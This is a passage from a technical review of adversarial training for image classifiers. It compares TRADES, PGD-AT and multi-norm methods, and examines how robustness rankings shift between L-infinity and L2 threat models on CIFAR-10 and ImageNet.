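| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

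TCN outperforms the best PGD-AT network at every budget under PGD, but only at 1/255 under AutoAttack. On WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, it leads by 1.5 points under PGD and trails by 13.0 under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's own AutoAttack results therefore contradict their claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best PGD-AT network at every budget under all the attacks. The drop of about 20 points from PGD to AutoAttack on ResNet-18 at 8/255 is a strong sign that PGD overestimates the network's robustness.

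TCN's clean accuracy of 93.85% also depends on setting it for no attack. With that setting, its accuracy is only 11.68% under a PGD attack of 8/255. An operator who can't tell which images are attacked has to choose one setting for all of them. With the setting fixed at 8/255, TCN has 87.44% clean accuracy and 25.28% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD, at 8/255. The ordinary PGD-AT network trained at 4/255 does better on both, with 88.51% and 26.78%. Under AutoAttack, then, TCN with a fixed setting doesn't improve on the trade-off curve a developer gets by varying the training radius.

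### A TRADES result with no known explanation

Hou and Liu also trained ResNet-18 with TRADES as a baseline, at weights of 0.2 and 2.0. At 0.2, their network had 91.49% clean accuracy and 3.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 37.71% under attack for Zhang and colleagues' network at 1/λ = 0.2. At 2.0, the difference was much smaller, with Hou and Liu's network at 41.50% and Zhang and colleagues' at 48.22%.

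A difference in notation can't be the cause. Hou and Liu call the weight λ. If they divided the penalty by λ, as the original formula does, λ = 0.2 would mean β = 5 and λ = 2.0 would mean β = 0.5. The network trained with λ = 0.2 should then have the lower clean accuracy, but it has 91.49%, compared with 81.92% for the network trained with λ = 2.0. The slightly different test budgets, 8/255 and 0.031, account for well under a percentage point of the difference.

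The default setting of PyTorch's divergence function is a better candidate, but it doesn't explain both results on its own. It averages over the ten classes, which would turn weights of 0.2 and 2.0 into 0.02 and 0.2. An effective weight of 0.02 could easily leave a network with 3% robust accuracy. But the network trained at 2.0 should then resemble the original one trained at 0.2, which had 89.56% clean accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower.

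The low weight decay and long training could explain why the network trained with a trade-off weight of 2.0 is 6.7 points less robust than the original. They are less likely to explain the 34-point gap at 0.2, because the effects Pang and colleagues measured are several times smaller, although their main comparisons did not include a weight decay as low as 0.00002. Robust overfitting might be worse at small trade-off weights, but neither paper tested this.

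The original figure might also be too high because Zhang and colleagues measured it with PGD, and gradient masking at low weights can make PGD overestimate robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is also very sensitive to the weight in this range, rising by 11 points between weights of 0.1 and 0.2 in the original sweep.

The cause is still unknown. To find it, someone could train at β = 0.2 with the original code, then change the averaging, the weight decay and the training length one at a time, testing each network with AutoAttack. Until then, the 3.31% is not good evidence against TRADES, especially since Zhang and colleagues recommend weights between 1 and 10.

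### Comparing two methods fairly

For a fair comparison, PGD-AT and TRADES need the same architecture, data and number of trials, and each should get its own best weight decay and learning rate from the same list of values. If TRADES has a sweep over β, PGD-AT should have one over its training radius. For a test budget of 8/255, radii of 4/255, 6/255, 8/255, 9.6/255 and 12/255 would match a five-value sweep over β.

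Unequal tuning biases a comparison even when the settings make no real difference, because the method with more trials has more chances of a lucky score. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, describes a stricter approach in which many of the baselines received at least as much tuning time as the new method, which used the same settings on every dataset. The paper also warns that repeated tuning on a few datasets can indirectly overfit their test images, even with a proper validation split.

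The next step is to compare the methods at the same clean accuracy. Two networks rarely match exactly, but the old method's curve gives an exchange rate r, the robust points it gains for each clean point it loses. The new method's lead at matched clean accuracy is then approximately

D = (difference in robust accuracy) + r × (difference in clean accuracy)

where both differences are new minus old. With a weight decay of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues' TRADES network has 1.64 points more robust accuracy than their PGD-AT network and 2.03 points less clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' PGD-AT networks gained 1.01 robust points for 1.25 clean points between radii of 8/255 and 9.6/255, so r is about 0.8. At that rate D is zero, and TRADES has no lead at all. If r were 0.5, TRADES would lead by 0.6 points, and if r were 1.5, it would trail by 1.4. The rate is borrowed from another pipeline here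 and is itself noisy, so a real comparison needs both curves from the same one.

Noise in clean accuracy also affects D. If the two kinds of noise are independent, spreads of 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 in clean accuracy, with r = 0.8 and three seeds per method, give D a standard error of about 0.8. The standard error may be smaller, because a run with unusually high clean accuracy may also have lower robust accuracy, so the errors partly cancel. The simplest way to account for this is to compute robust accuracy + r × clean accuracy for every seed and use the spread of that sum.

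A claim that one method dominates another is justified only if D, measured with AutoAttack, exceeds about two standard errors at every clean accuracy both methods can reach. If the lead holds only between 80% and 83% clean accuracy, the claim should be limited to that range.

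## How scores and rankings change between L-infinity and L2

A method that wins a fair comparison under L-infinity may still lose under L2, because changing the norm changes both the scores and the networks' ranking. On CIFAR-10, the scores change mainly because of the standard perturbation budgets, and the ranking changes mainly because the networks were trained on different norms.

### Why the scores differ in size

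Croce and colleagues list these networks at the top of RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 tables:

| Track | Architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |

The L2 leader has 11.3 points more robust accuracy than the L-infinity leader, but it is a smaller and older network. Comparing recipes that researchers trained once for each norm is more informative. Thirteen recipes appear in both tables with the same paper, architecture and, as far as the model names show, extra data. The L2 version always scores higher, by 14.3 to 24.7 points and by 17.7 on average. Bunzel reported averages for the two tracks that are 23 points apart, so about five points of that difference probably reflect which networks each track contains.

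Clean accuracy explains part of the gap between L-infinity and L2 robust accuracy. In one of the thirteen recipes, Engstrom and others trained a ResNet-50 for each threat model. The L-infinity network has 87.03% clean and 49.25% robust accuracy, and the L2 network has 90.83% and 69.24%. Of the 20.0-point difference in robust accuracy, 3.8 points come from the L2 network's higher clean accuracy. The other 16.2 points come from the attack, which lowers accuracy by 37.8 points for the L-infinity network and 21.6 points for the L2 network.

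On the leaderboard, each network faces only the norm it trained on. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in both norms on 1,000 images, and their pool includes the Engstrom pair and a pair of ResNet-18 networks by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli:

| Pair | Training norm | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 51.0% | 59.3% |
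| Engstrom | L2 | 29.6% | 70.3% |

The four combinations of training norm and test norm let us separate the effect of the test from the effect of matching training to it. The two Rade networks average 71.40% on the L2 test and 50.85% on the L-infinity test, so the L2 test is easier by 20.55 points. They average 67.35% on the norm they trained on and 54.90% on the other, so matching raises scores by 12.45 points.

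These two numbers account for how each network's score changes from L-infinity to L2. The L-infinity-trained network's score rises by only 20.55 − 12.45 = 8.1 points, because the L2 test is easier but no longer matches its training norm. The L2-trained network's score rises by 20.55 + 12.45 = 33.0 points, because the test is easier and now matches its training norm. For the Engstrom pair, the easier test adds 24.5 points and matching accounts for 16.2, so the L-infinity-trained network's score rises by 8.3 points and the L2-trained network's by 40.7.

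Both leaderboard tracks consist of matched networks, so matching doesn't explain the gap between them. For the Rade pair, the gap is 77.1 − 57.6 = 19.5 points. The easier L2 test adds 20.55 points, and the L2-trained network's slightly lower average over both tests subtracts 1.05. For the Engstrom pair, the gap is 19.3 points. The easier test adds 24.5, and the L2-trained network's lower average subtracts 5.2. A larger L2 budget would shrink the gap between the tracks and could reverse it.

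The Rade networks may not have been trained on the same data. RobustBench lists two L-infinity versions of this ResNet-18, trained with different extra images, and only one L2 version. The matched gap on the full test set is 18.5 points with one L-infinity version and 19.1 with the other, so the choice of version has little effect on that comparison.

L2 scores can also be lower than L-infinity scores. The study's ten ImageNet networks were all trained on L-infinity, and they average 43.2% at L-infinity 4/255 and 16.2% at L2 3.0. On CIFAR-10, the 11 L-infinity-trained networks with any robustness average 4.9 points more under L2 than under L-infinity. The ImageNet L2 budget is larger relative to its L-infinity budget, as the earlier comparison of the two balls showed. The study has no L2-trained ImageNet networks, so its results can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of training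 and testing on the same norm. If using the same norm helped as much on ImageNet as in the CIFAR-10 pairs, the L2 test would still be 11 to 15 points harder after accounting for that benefit.

### Why the order changes

Which of the two Rade networks is more robust depends on the threat model. The L-infinity-trained network leads by 13.5 points under L-infinity but trails by 11.4 under L2. The ranking of the two Engstrom networks also reverses, with the leader ahead by 21.4 points under L-infinity and by 11.0 under L2.

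Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all 20 CIFAR-10 networks of Scionis and colleagues, the correlation between the L-infinity and L2 rankings at the standard budgets is 0.43. This modest agreement depends on three networks that score 0.0% under L-infinity and less than 8% under L2. For the other 17, the correlation is 0.08, so a network's rank under one norm is almost no help in predicting its rank under the other.

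The correlation rises to 0.70 among the 11 robust networks trained only on L-infinity. It is higher still when each network is trained and tested on the same norm. The 13 RobustBench recipes rank in almost the same order by their L-infinity versions as by their L2 versions, with a correlation of 0.99. The only differences are two swaps between neighbours.

These results suggest that rankings differ mainly because of the training norm. A good recipe, with a large network and plenty of data, tends to work well for either norm if the network is retrained for it, but without retraining, a network that is excellent under one norm may be mediocre under the other. The thirteen recipes are not a random sample, because their developers chose to submit them to both tracks, and their L-infinity scores range widely, from 41% to 71%. The order of closely matched recipes is harder to predict. For example,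 one recipe leads another by 0.63 points under L-infinity but trails it by 0.75 points under L2.

Training norm does not explain every change. A network that Gowal and others trained on L-infinity in 2021, with generated images, ranks third at L-infinity 8/255 with 66.5%. At L2 0.5 it scores 64.2% and ranks 13th of 20, behind eight other L-infinity-trained networks. A network by Wang and others, which shares first place under L-infinity, scores 71.1% under L2, 6.9 points higher than the Gowal network. Judging by the RobustBench entries that match the two networks, about half of that difference comes from clean accuracy, which is 92.44% for the Wang network and 88.74% for the Gowal network, and the rest has no clear explanation.

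### Whole curves instead of one budget

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the test budget. Scionis and colleagues drew these curves with their minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change to each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images for which this change exceeds the budget, so one search per image gives the whole curve. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks under four norms: L-infinity, L2, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values). They ran three sets of attacks on each network, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

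They summarise each curve with the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a network's curve by the area under a "defense frontier". The frontier is the curve of an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best network in the pool. The area under a curve equals the average smallest change, where an image that the network misclassifies without an attack counts as zero. An invented example with four images shows how the index works:

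| | Smallest change per image | Robust at 0.5 | Robust at 0.85 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 75% | 0% | 0.575 | 79% |
| Network B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 | 50% | 50% | 0.650 | 90% |
| Frontier | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 75% | 50% | 0.725 | 100% |

A is more robust at a budget of 0.5, but B is more robust at 0.85, so their curves cross between those budgets. B has the higher index because its advantage at large budgets outweighs A's at smaller ones.

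The CIFAR-10 results of Scionis and colleagues show large differences between the norms:

| Network | Training norm | L-infinity: index and place | L2: index and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (2021) | L-infinity | 87.7, 1st | 54.2, 16th |
| Rade | L-infinity | 70.7, 9th | 56.4, 13th |
| Rade | L2 | 54.5, 12th | 82.0, 1st |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 62.5, 11th | 48.5, 17th |
| Engstrom | L2 | 43.2, 17th | 63.7, 5th |
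| Jiang | L1 | 43.3, 16th | 73.9, 3rd |

The Gowal network falls from first place under L-infinity to 16th under L2. Six of the 15 networks above it were trained on L1, L2 or several norms at once, but it also ranks only tenth among the 11 robust networks trained on L-infinity. Its low rank therefore isn't due only to comparison with networks trained on other norms.

Whether the norms seem to agree also depends on the measure. The table gives the rank correlation between L-infinity and L2, calculated from the study's scores:

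| Networks | At the standard budgets | By the index |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 20 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, without the three that fail | 0.08 | −0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 11 L-infinity-trained | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, all 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The index makes the disagreement larger on CIFAR-10 but the agreement stronger on ImageNet. A likely reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that clean accuracy, which helps a network in both norms, matters most at small budgets. The index also covers large budgets, where the training norm matters more.

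Two networks can swap ranks under L2 as the attack budget grows. On CIFAR-10, this happens with the Wang network and a network that Maini and others trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity together. At the standard budget of 0.5, Wang's network has 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and Maini's has 58.9%. Wang's accuracy then falls faster, and Maini's network is ahead at larger budgets, so testing only at 0.5 would miss the reversal. Their indices are nearly equal, at 59.5 and 60.4.

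Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, whose L-infinity curves cross beyond the standard budget, but their scores imply at least one more. The Gowal network scores 1.3 points lower than Wang's at 8/255 and also seems to have lower clean accuracy, yet the area under its curve is larger. Its curve must therefore be higher than Wang's at some budgets, almost certainly above 8/255.

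Across ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking. Some of this movement is probably noise, because with 1,000 images the difference between two scores can have a standard error of about 1 point. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the networks in 9th to 13th place are within 1.6 points of each other. At very large budgets, nearly every network scores close to 0%, so a few images can decide the order.

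**Limits of the index.** The index depends on which networks are in the pool. If network A in the example were removed, the frontier would become B's own curve, and B's index would rise from 90% to 100% even though B had not changed. The remaining networks would keep their order, which depends only on their average distances. An index of 87.7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other indices from the same pool, and "16th of 20" depends on which 19 other networks the researchers included.

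The index also gives equal weight to every budget up to the one where the frontier reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, that range includes L-infinity budgets above 8/255, where some attacked images no longer show their original class. A developer who cares only about small changes should compare the curves at small budgets instead of the total area.

Comparing curves can also save computing time. More attack effort can only lower a curve, so a candidate network can be rejected early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. Under L-infinity, Maini's network can be rejected this way when compared with Gowal's, using a third of the full number of passes.

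### Evidence that the norms agree

The ImageNet results look much more consistent across norms. Three networks by Singh and others rank in the top four on the index under all four norms, although they were trained only on L-infinity. Their L2 accuracies under AutoAttack, 31.4% to 34.3%, are the three highest in the pool.

The ten networks fall into two groups, which partly explains this agreement. Five score between 20% and 34% under L2, and the other five score below 7%. The higher-scoring five also lead under L-infinity, so the overall correlation is bound to be high. The order within the top five is much less stable. The network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and others is first under L-infinity, with 53.9%, and last of the five under L2, with 20.3%.

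A second study, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between the L-infinity and L2 results of 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. The researchers left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its features for 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the result on 994 images. They used an L2 budget of 0.25 and an L-infinity budget of 0.375/255, both less than a tenth of the usual ImageNet budgets.

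The 0.97 is not a correlation between robust accuracies. It compares a quantity called drift, which measures how much more damage an iterative attack does than a one-step attack:

drift = (drop in margin after ten steps − drop after one step) / (ε‖g‖\*)

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, g is the gradient of the margin, and ‖g‖\* is its dual norm. The denominator is the first-order estimate of the largest possible drop in the margin. For example, if that estimate is 2.0 and the margin falls by 1.2 after one step and by 1.8 after ten, then the drift is (1.8 − 1.2)/2.0 = 0.3. Huang and colleagues use drift to predict which encoders will lose most of their measured robustness when the attack gets more steps. An encoder with high drift under L2 nearly always has high drift under L-infinity, but its rank by robust accuracy could still differ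 between the two norms.

The radius, the pool and the metric could each explain why this study finds so much more agreement than the CIFAR-10 rankings do. Huang and colleagues varied the radius by keeping the L2 budget at 0.25 and changing the L-infinity one:

| L-infinity budget | Rank correlation of drift with L2 | Median accuracy after ten steps, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 0.90 | 66.7% |
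| 0.375/255 | 0.97 | 48.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.93 | 33.4% |
| 0.75/255 | 0.81 | 15.1% |
| 1/255 | 0.62 | 6.2% |

Each encoder's accuracy is measured only on the images it classifies correctly without an attack. Agreement is strongest at 0.375/255 and falls at larger L-infinity budgets. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to the attack fooling most encoders on nearly every image by 1/255. Agreement at the same budget might be stronger among networks that can withstand the attack.

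The pool of encoders is probably a larger part of the explanation. None of the 42 was trained against attacks in either norm, so none was specialised to one. Limiting the CIFAR-10 pool to L-infinity-trained networks has a similar effect, raising the correlation at the standard budgets from 0.08 to 0.70. Adversarially trained encoders also differ from ordinary ones on the problem that drift is meant to detect. In four same-architecture comparisons at an L2 budget of 0.25, the adversarially trained encoders lost no accuracy when the attack was lengthened from 10 to 200 steps.

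The metric could matter too, but these results don't show how much. A direct test would rank the same encoders by robust accuracy under both norms, with budgets chosen to give similar average accuracies. Without that test, the 0.97 is evidence about drift in ordinary encoders at very small radii and does not contradict the reversals among adversarially trained networks.

### Attacks that neither norm describes

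A real attacker may not respect either norm. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested which kind of training helps more against attacks that a network has not met. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight kinds of attack at several radii. For networks trained on L-infinity or L2, six of the eight were unforeseen:

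- L1 changes, which can concentrate on a few pixels
- Elastic warping of the image
- Changes to the frequencies that the JPEG format stores
- Fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise, each with settings that the attacker optimises

The attacks differ in strength, so Kang and colleagues scored each network relative to networks trained on the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

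Both sums cover the same six attack sizes. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained specifically for that attack. The table gives their results for the two norms and the average over the six unforeseen attacks, with the radii converted to pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity score | L2 score | Unforeseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
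| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

The best L2-trained network has an unforeseen average of 50.7, compared with 42.3 for the best L-infinity-trained network. Raising the L-infinity radius from 4/255 to 16/255 improves the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowers the unforeseen average by almost 5. Someone who tested only under L-infinity would wrongly conclude that the larger radius had made the network more robust in general.

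The headline comparison is also between models with different clean accuracies, 76.8% for L2 and 83.9% for L-infinity. Linear interpolation between the first two L2 rows gives an unforeseen average of 42.3 at 83.9% clean accuracy, the same as the L-infinity result. At 79.8%, the same method gives about 48.6 for L2 and 42.2 for L-infinity. L2 training therefore has a clear advantage only if the developer gives up several points of clean accuracy and uses a radius well above the usual L2 budget of 3.0.

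Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. These attacks are easier to resist than attacks that accept any wrong class, so the underlying accuracies can't be compared with AutoAttack scores. L2 training substantially improved the scores against every unforeseen attack except fog.

Newer results also favor L2 training. In tests by Scionis and colleagues with an L1 budget of 12, Rade's L2-trained network keeps 43.1% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained version keeps 5.3%. RobustBench also measures accuracy on images with ordinary, non-adversarial damage such as noise and blur. A WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and others has 88.23% accuracy on these images when trained on L2 and 82.82% when trained on L-infinity. The L2 version also has 3.5 points more clean accuracy, which accounts for most of its 5.4-point lead.

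Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on images with particular kinds of damage. On 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and 22.0% to 38.8% for three L-infinity-trained networks. The fog is random rather than chosen by an attacker. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average over all the kinds of damage in the test.

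### How to read a claim made in one norm

If a paper gives a score in one norm only, the networks that Scionis and colleagues tested provide a rough guide to the other:

| Known score | Likely score in the other norm |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained, at L-infinity 8/255 | From 2 points lower to 8 points higher at L2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, at L2 0.5 | 33 to 41 points lower at L-infinity 8/255 |
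| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained, at L-infinity 4/255 | 17 to 39 points lower at L2 3.0 |

These ranges apply only at these budgets. They come from 11, 4 and 10 networks, so other networks could easily fall outside them. The L2 figures for L-infinity-trained networks are probably slightly too high, because AutoAttack misses some L2 adversarial examples on such networks.

Claiming that one trained network is more robust than another requires testing both in each norm that matters to the user. If the networks were trained on different norms, their ranking is likely to reverse when the test norm changes. If they were trained on the same norm, a large lead will often carry over to the other norm, but the Gowal network shows that this can't be assumed. Testing at two or three perturbation budgets around the standard one would show whether the ranking changes at nearby budgets.

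A claim that a training method is better is easier to extend to the other norm, because anyone can retrain with the method for that norm. The thirteen RobustBench recipes suggest that a lead of several points usually survives retraining, while a lead of about one point may not. If a paper tests an L-infinity-trained network under L2 without retraining it, a poor result shows that the network transfers poorly, but not that the method fails for L2.

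## Resetting the weight for another norm, or for both norms at once

Anyone who retrains a method for another norm has to choose its trade-off weight again. The TRADES loss has the same form under L-infinity and L2, but the attack searches a different ball, so the divergence that β multiplies changes in size. A β that balances clean accuracy and robustness well in one norm can be too small or too large in the other.

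### What the same beta does in another ball

If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image moves the class scores about 2.8 times as far as an L2 attack of 0.5. For small attacks, the divergence grows with the square of that distance, so it is nearly eight times as large under the L-infinity attack.

Larger attacks can widen the gap. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 90%, so that class's score is 2.2 higher than the other's. An L2 attack reduces this lead by 1.0 and an L-infinity attack by 2.8.

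| | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class under attack | 77% | 35% |
| Divergence | 0.059 | 0.654 |
| Divergence × 6 | 0.35 | 3.92 |

The clean cross-entropy is 0.105 under both norms. At β = 6, the penalty is about 3 times the clean cross-entropy under L2 and 37 times under L-infinity. Under L2, β would have to be about 67 to match the L-infinity penalty at β = 6.

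A β of 67 still isn't a sensible choice. The L2 attack has not changed the network's prediction, so there is less to repair, and a very large β would still lower clean accuracy. The comparison also reverses for a network whose gradient is concentrated in fewer than about 254 values, because the L2 attack then moves the scores further than the L-infinity attack does. Training changes the gradient too. This calculation is a reason to run a new sweep but can't replace one.

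### Two TRADES runs at L2 0.5

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 twice with TRADES at an L2 radius of 0.5. The first run used the official code and its settings. They suspected those settings suited L-infinity better, so the second run used the settings of their own PGD-AT networks. The table also includes their PGD-AT result for comparison.

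| Training | Clean | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, official settings | 86.22% | 68.81% | 43.80% |
| TRADES, retuned settings | 90.87% | 71.02% | 39.53% |
| PGD-AT, retuned settings | 90.79% | 70.42% | 38.20% |

The retuned TRADES network is better on clean images and at the training radius, but 4.27 points worse at a budget of 1.0. If accuracy falls linearly between the two budgets, the robustness curves cross at about 0.67.

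Which method looks better at 0.5 also depends on the settings. With the official settings, TRADES is 1.61 points less robust than PGD-AT, and its clean accuracy is 4.57 points lower. With the retuned settings, it is 0.60 points more robust and has almost the same clean accuracy. A lead this small from single runs may be due to chance.

Too much weight on robustness could explain the first run's results, but this can't be confirmed because Augustin and colleagues don't give β for either run and much else changed. The first run's lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy at 1.0 fit that explanation, and in a sweep a β that is too large can lower both clean and robust accuracy at the training radius. However, their own recipe has 220 epochs, a weight decay of 0.0005 and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, including blanked-out squares), while the official code stops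 at epoch 76 and has a weight decay of 0.0002. They also picked checkpoints by accuracy on the test images, which probably inflates the retuned run's results slightly.

The experiment shows that an L-infinity recipe can do poorly under L2, but not how much of the poor performance comes from β. Repeating the retuned run at several values of β would separate its effect from that of the rest of the recipe.

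### Whether later work reset the weight

Gowal and colleagues took the opposite approach and carried their L-infinity hyperparameters over to L2. They changed the step size of the training attack from 2/255 to 15/255. Their largest TRADES networks, tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, had these results:

| Training data | L-infinity 8/255: clean / robust | L2 0.5: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% / 57.20% | 90.90% / 74.50% |
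| With extra unlabelled images | 91.10% / 65.88% | 94.74% / 80.53% |

Both L2 scores were records at the time, 5.26 and 7.62 points above the previous ones, so a recipe carried over from L-infinity can work well. But the gains are weak evidence about β, because the earlier L2 records came from much smaller ResNet-50 networks. A separate L2 sweep might have produced higher scores.

Later papers often report both norms without isolating the effect of the weight. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% under L-infinity and 84.86% under L2 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) by training on images from a newer generative model. These scores show that the approach works in both norms, but not whether β suited both equally well. The augmentation comparisons in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) are at L-infinity 8/255, so they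 can't show how well β suits L2 either.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replaces the KL divergence penalty with a squared error and uses β = 4 to train an L-infinity network that reaches 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy. The squared error between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, while the KL divergence has no upper limit, so this β is not comparable with a β of 4 in ordinary TRADES.

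*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weight for both norms. It adds a penalty on correlations between a network's parameters, with a weight α. For PGD-AT, α was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN in both norms. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.34 points for L-infinity and 0.59 for L2. On SVHN, the gains were 3.92 and 9.43 points, so the norm with the larger gain depended on the dataset. There are no AutoAttack results for these networks, so part of the 9.43-point gain could be false robustness.

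### Training for several norms at once

A developer who needs robustness in both norms has a second balance to set. The simplest loss is

w · (worst L-infinity loss) + (1 − w) · (worst L2 loss)

where w plays the same role between the norms as β does between clean and robust accuracy. Most work on this problem also includes the L1 norm, usually with a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10. The main methods differ in how they combine the attacks:

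- **Average loss (AVG).** Tramèr and Boneh proposed running a separate attack for each norm and adding up the losses, which gives every norm the same weight.
- **Maximum loss (MAX).** Their other version trains only on the attack with the highest loss for each image.
- **Multi steepest descent (MSD).** Maini and colleagues combine the norms within a single attack. At each step, the attack tries one move per norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.
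- **Random choice (SAT).** Madaan and colleagues pick one norm at random for each batch.

MAX and MSD have no explicit w, but the budgets take its place. Suppose an image's worst loss is 1.2 under L-infinity and 0.9 under L2. MAX trains only on the L-infinity attack for this image. If the developer raises the L2 budget until the L2 loss exceeds 1.2, MAX trains on the L2 attack instead.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, compared these methods with their own, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT). E-AT uses either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each batch, and never an L2 attack. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at L-infinity 8/255, L2 0.5 and L1 12. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

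| Training | Clean | Union | Average | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 20.9% | 40.5% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 44.0% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 53.4% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% |
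| AVG | 84.6% | 40.1% | 53.8% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% |

MAX has 3.9 points higher union accuracy than AVG but 4.2 points lower clean accuracy, so choosing between them is partly another trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

The table also suggests that a developer who cares only about L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 may not need multi-norm training. An image must survive the L-infinity attack to count as robust to both, and the network trained only on L-infinity does best on that attack. Its accuracy under both attacks together is at most 48.1%, compared with at most 45.7% for any multi-norm network. Part of that difference comes from including L1 in the multi-norm training. Because these figures are upper limits, confirming the ranking would require testing both attacks on each image. Joint training makes more sense with a larger L2 budget or when L1 attacks matter.

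The methods also differ in training time. In a shorter fine-tuning test, Croce and Hein measured 160 seconds per epoch for E-AT, 306 for MSD and 466 for MAX. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) reports 47% union accuracy for MSD with 50 attack steps, at about ten times the training time of fast single-norm methods. With only five steps, MSD was no better than ordinary PGD-AT and took as long. The paper's scores may be somewhat high, perhaps because its L1 attack was weaker. It reports a union accuracy of 15% to 20% for L-infinity-trained networks, compared with 6.3% in the table above.

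### Why training can leave out L2

E-AT relies on the fact that if a linear classifier gives the right answer for two changes to an image, it also does so for any weighted average of them. A linear classifier that is robust to an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball is therefore robust to every weighted average of their points, and these averages include a larger L2 ball than the union of the two balls does.

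The dual norms give a short proof. For a linear classifier with weights v, the strongest attacks reduce the margin by ε₁‖v‖∞ under L1, ε∞‖v‖₁ under L-infinity and ε₂‖v‖₂ under L2. For any v,

‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖v‖₁ · ‖v‖∞

If ε₂ is at most √(ε₁ε∞), the damage from the L2 attack is at most the geometric mean of the damage from the L1 and L∞ attacks, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this limit on ε₂ is about 0.614, which is above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein print 0.6178 for the exact radius, but their formula also gives 0.614. Without mixtures of points from the L1 and L∞ balls, the two balls guarantee an L2 radius of only about 0.22.

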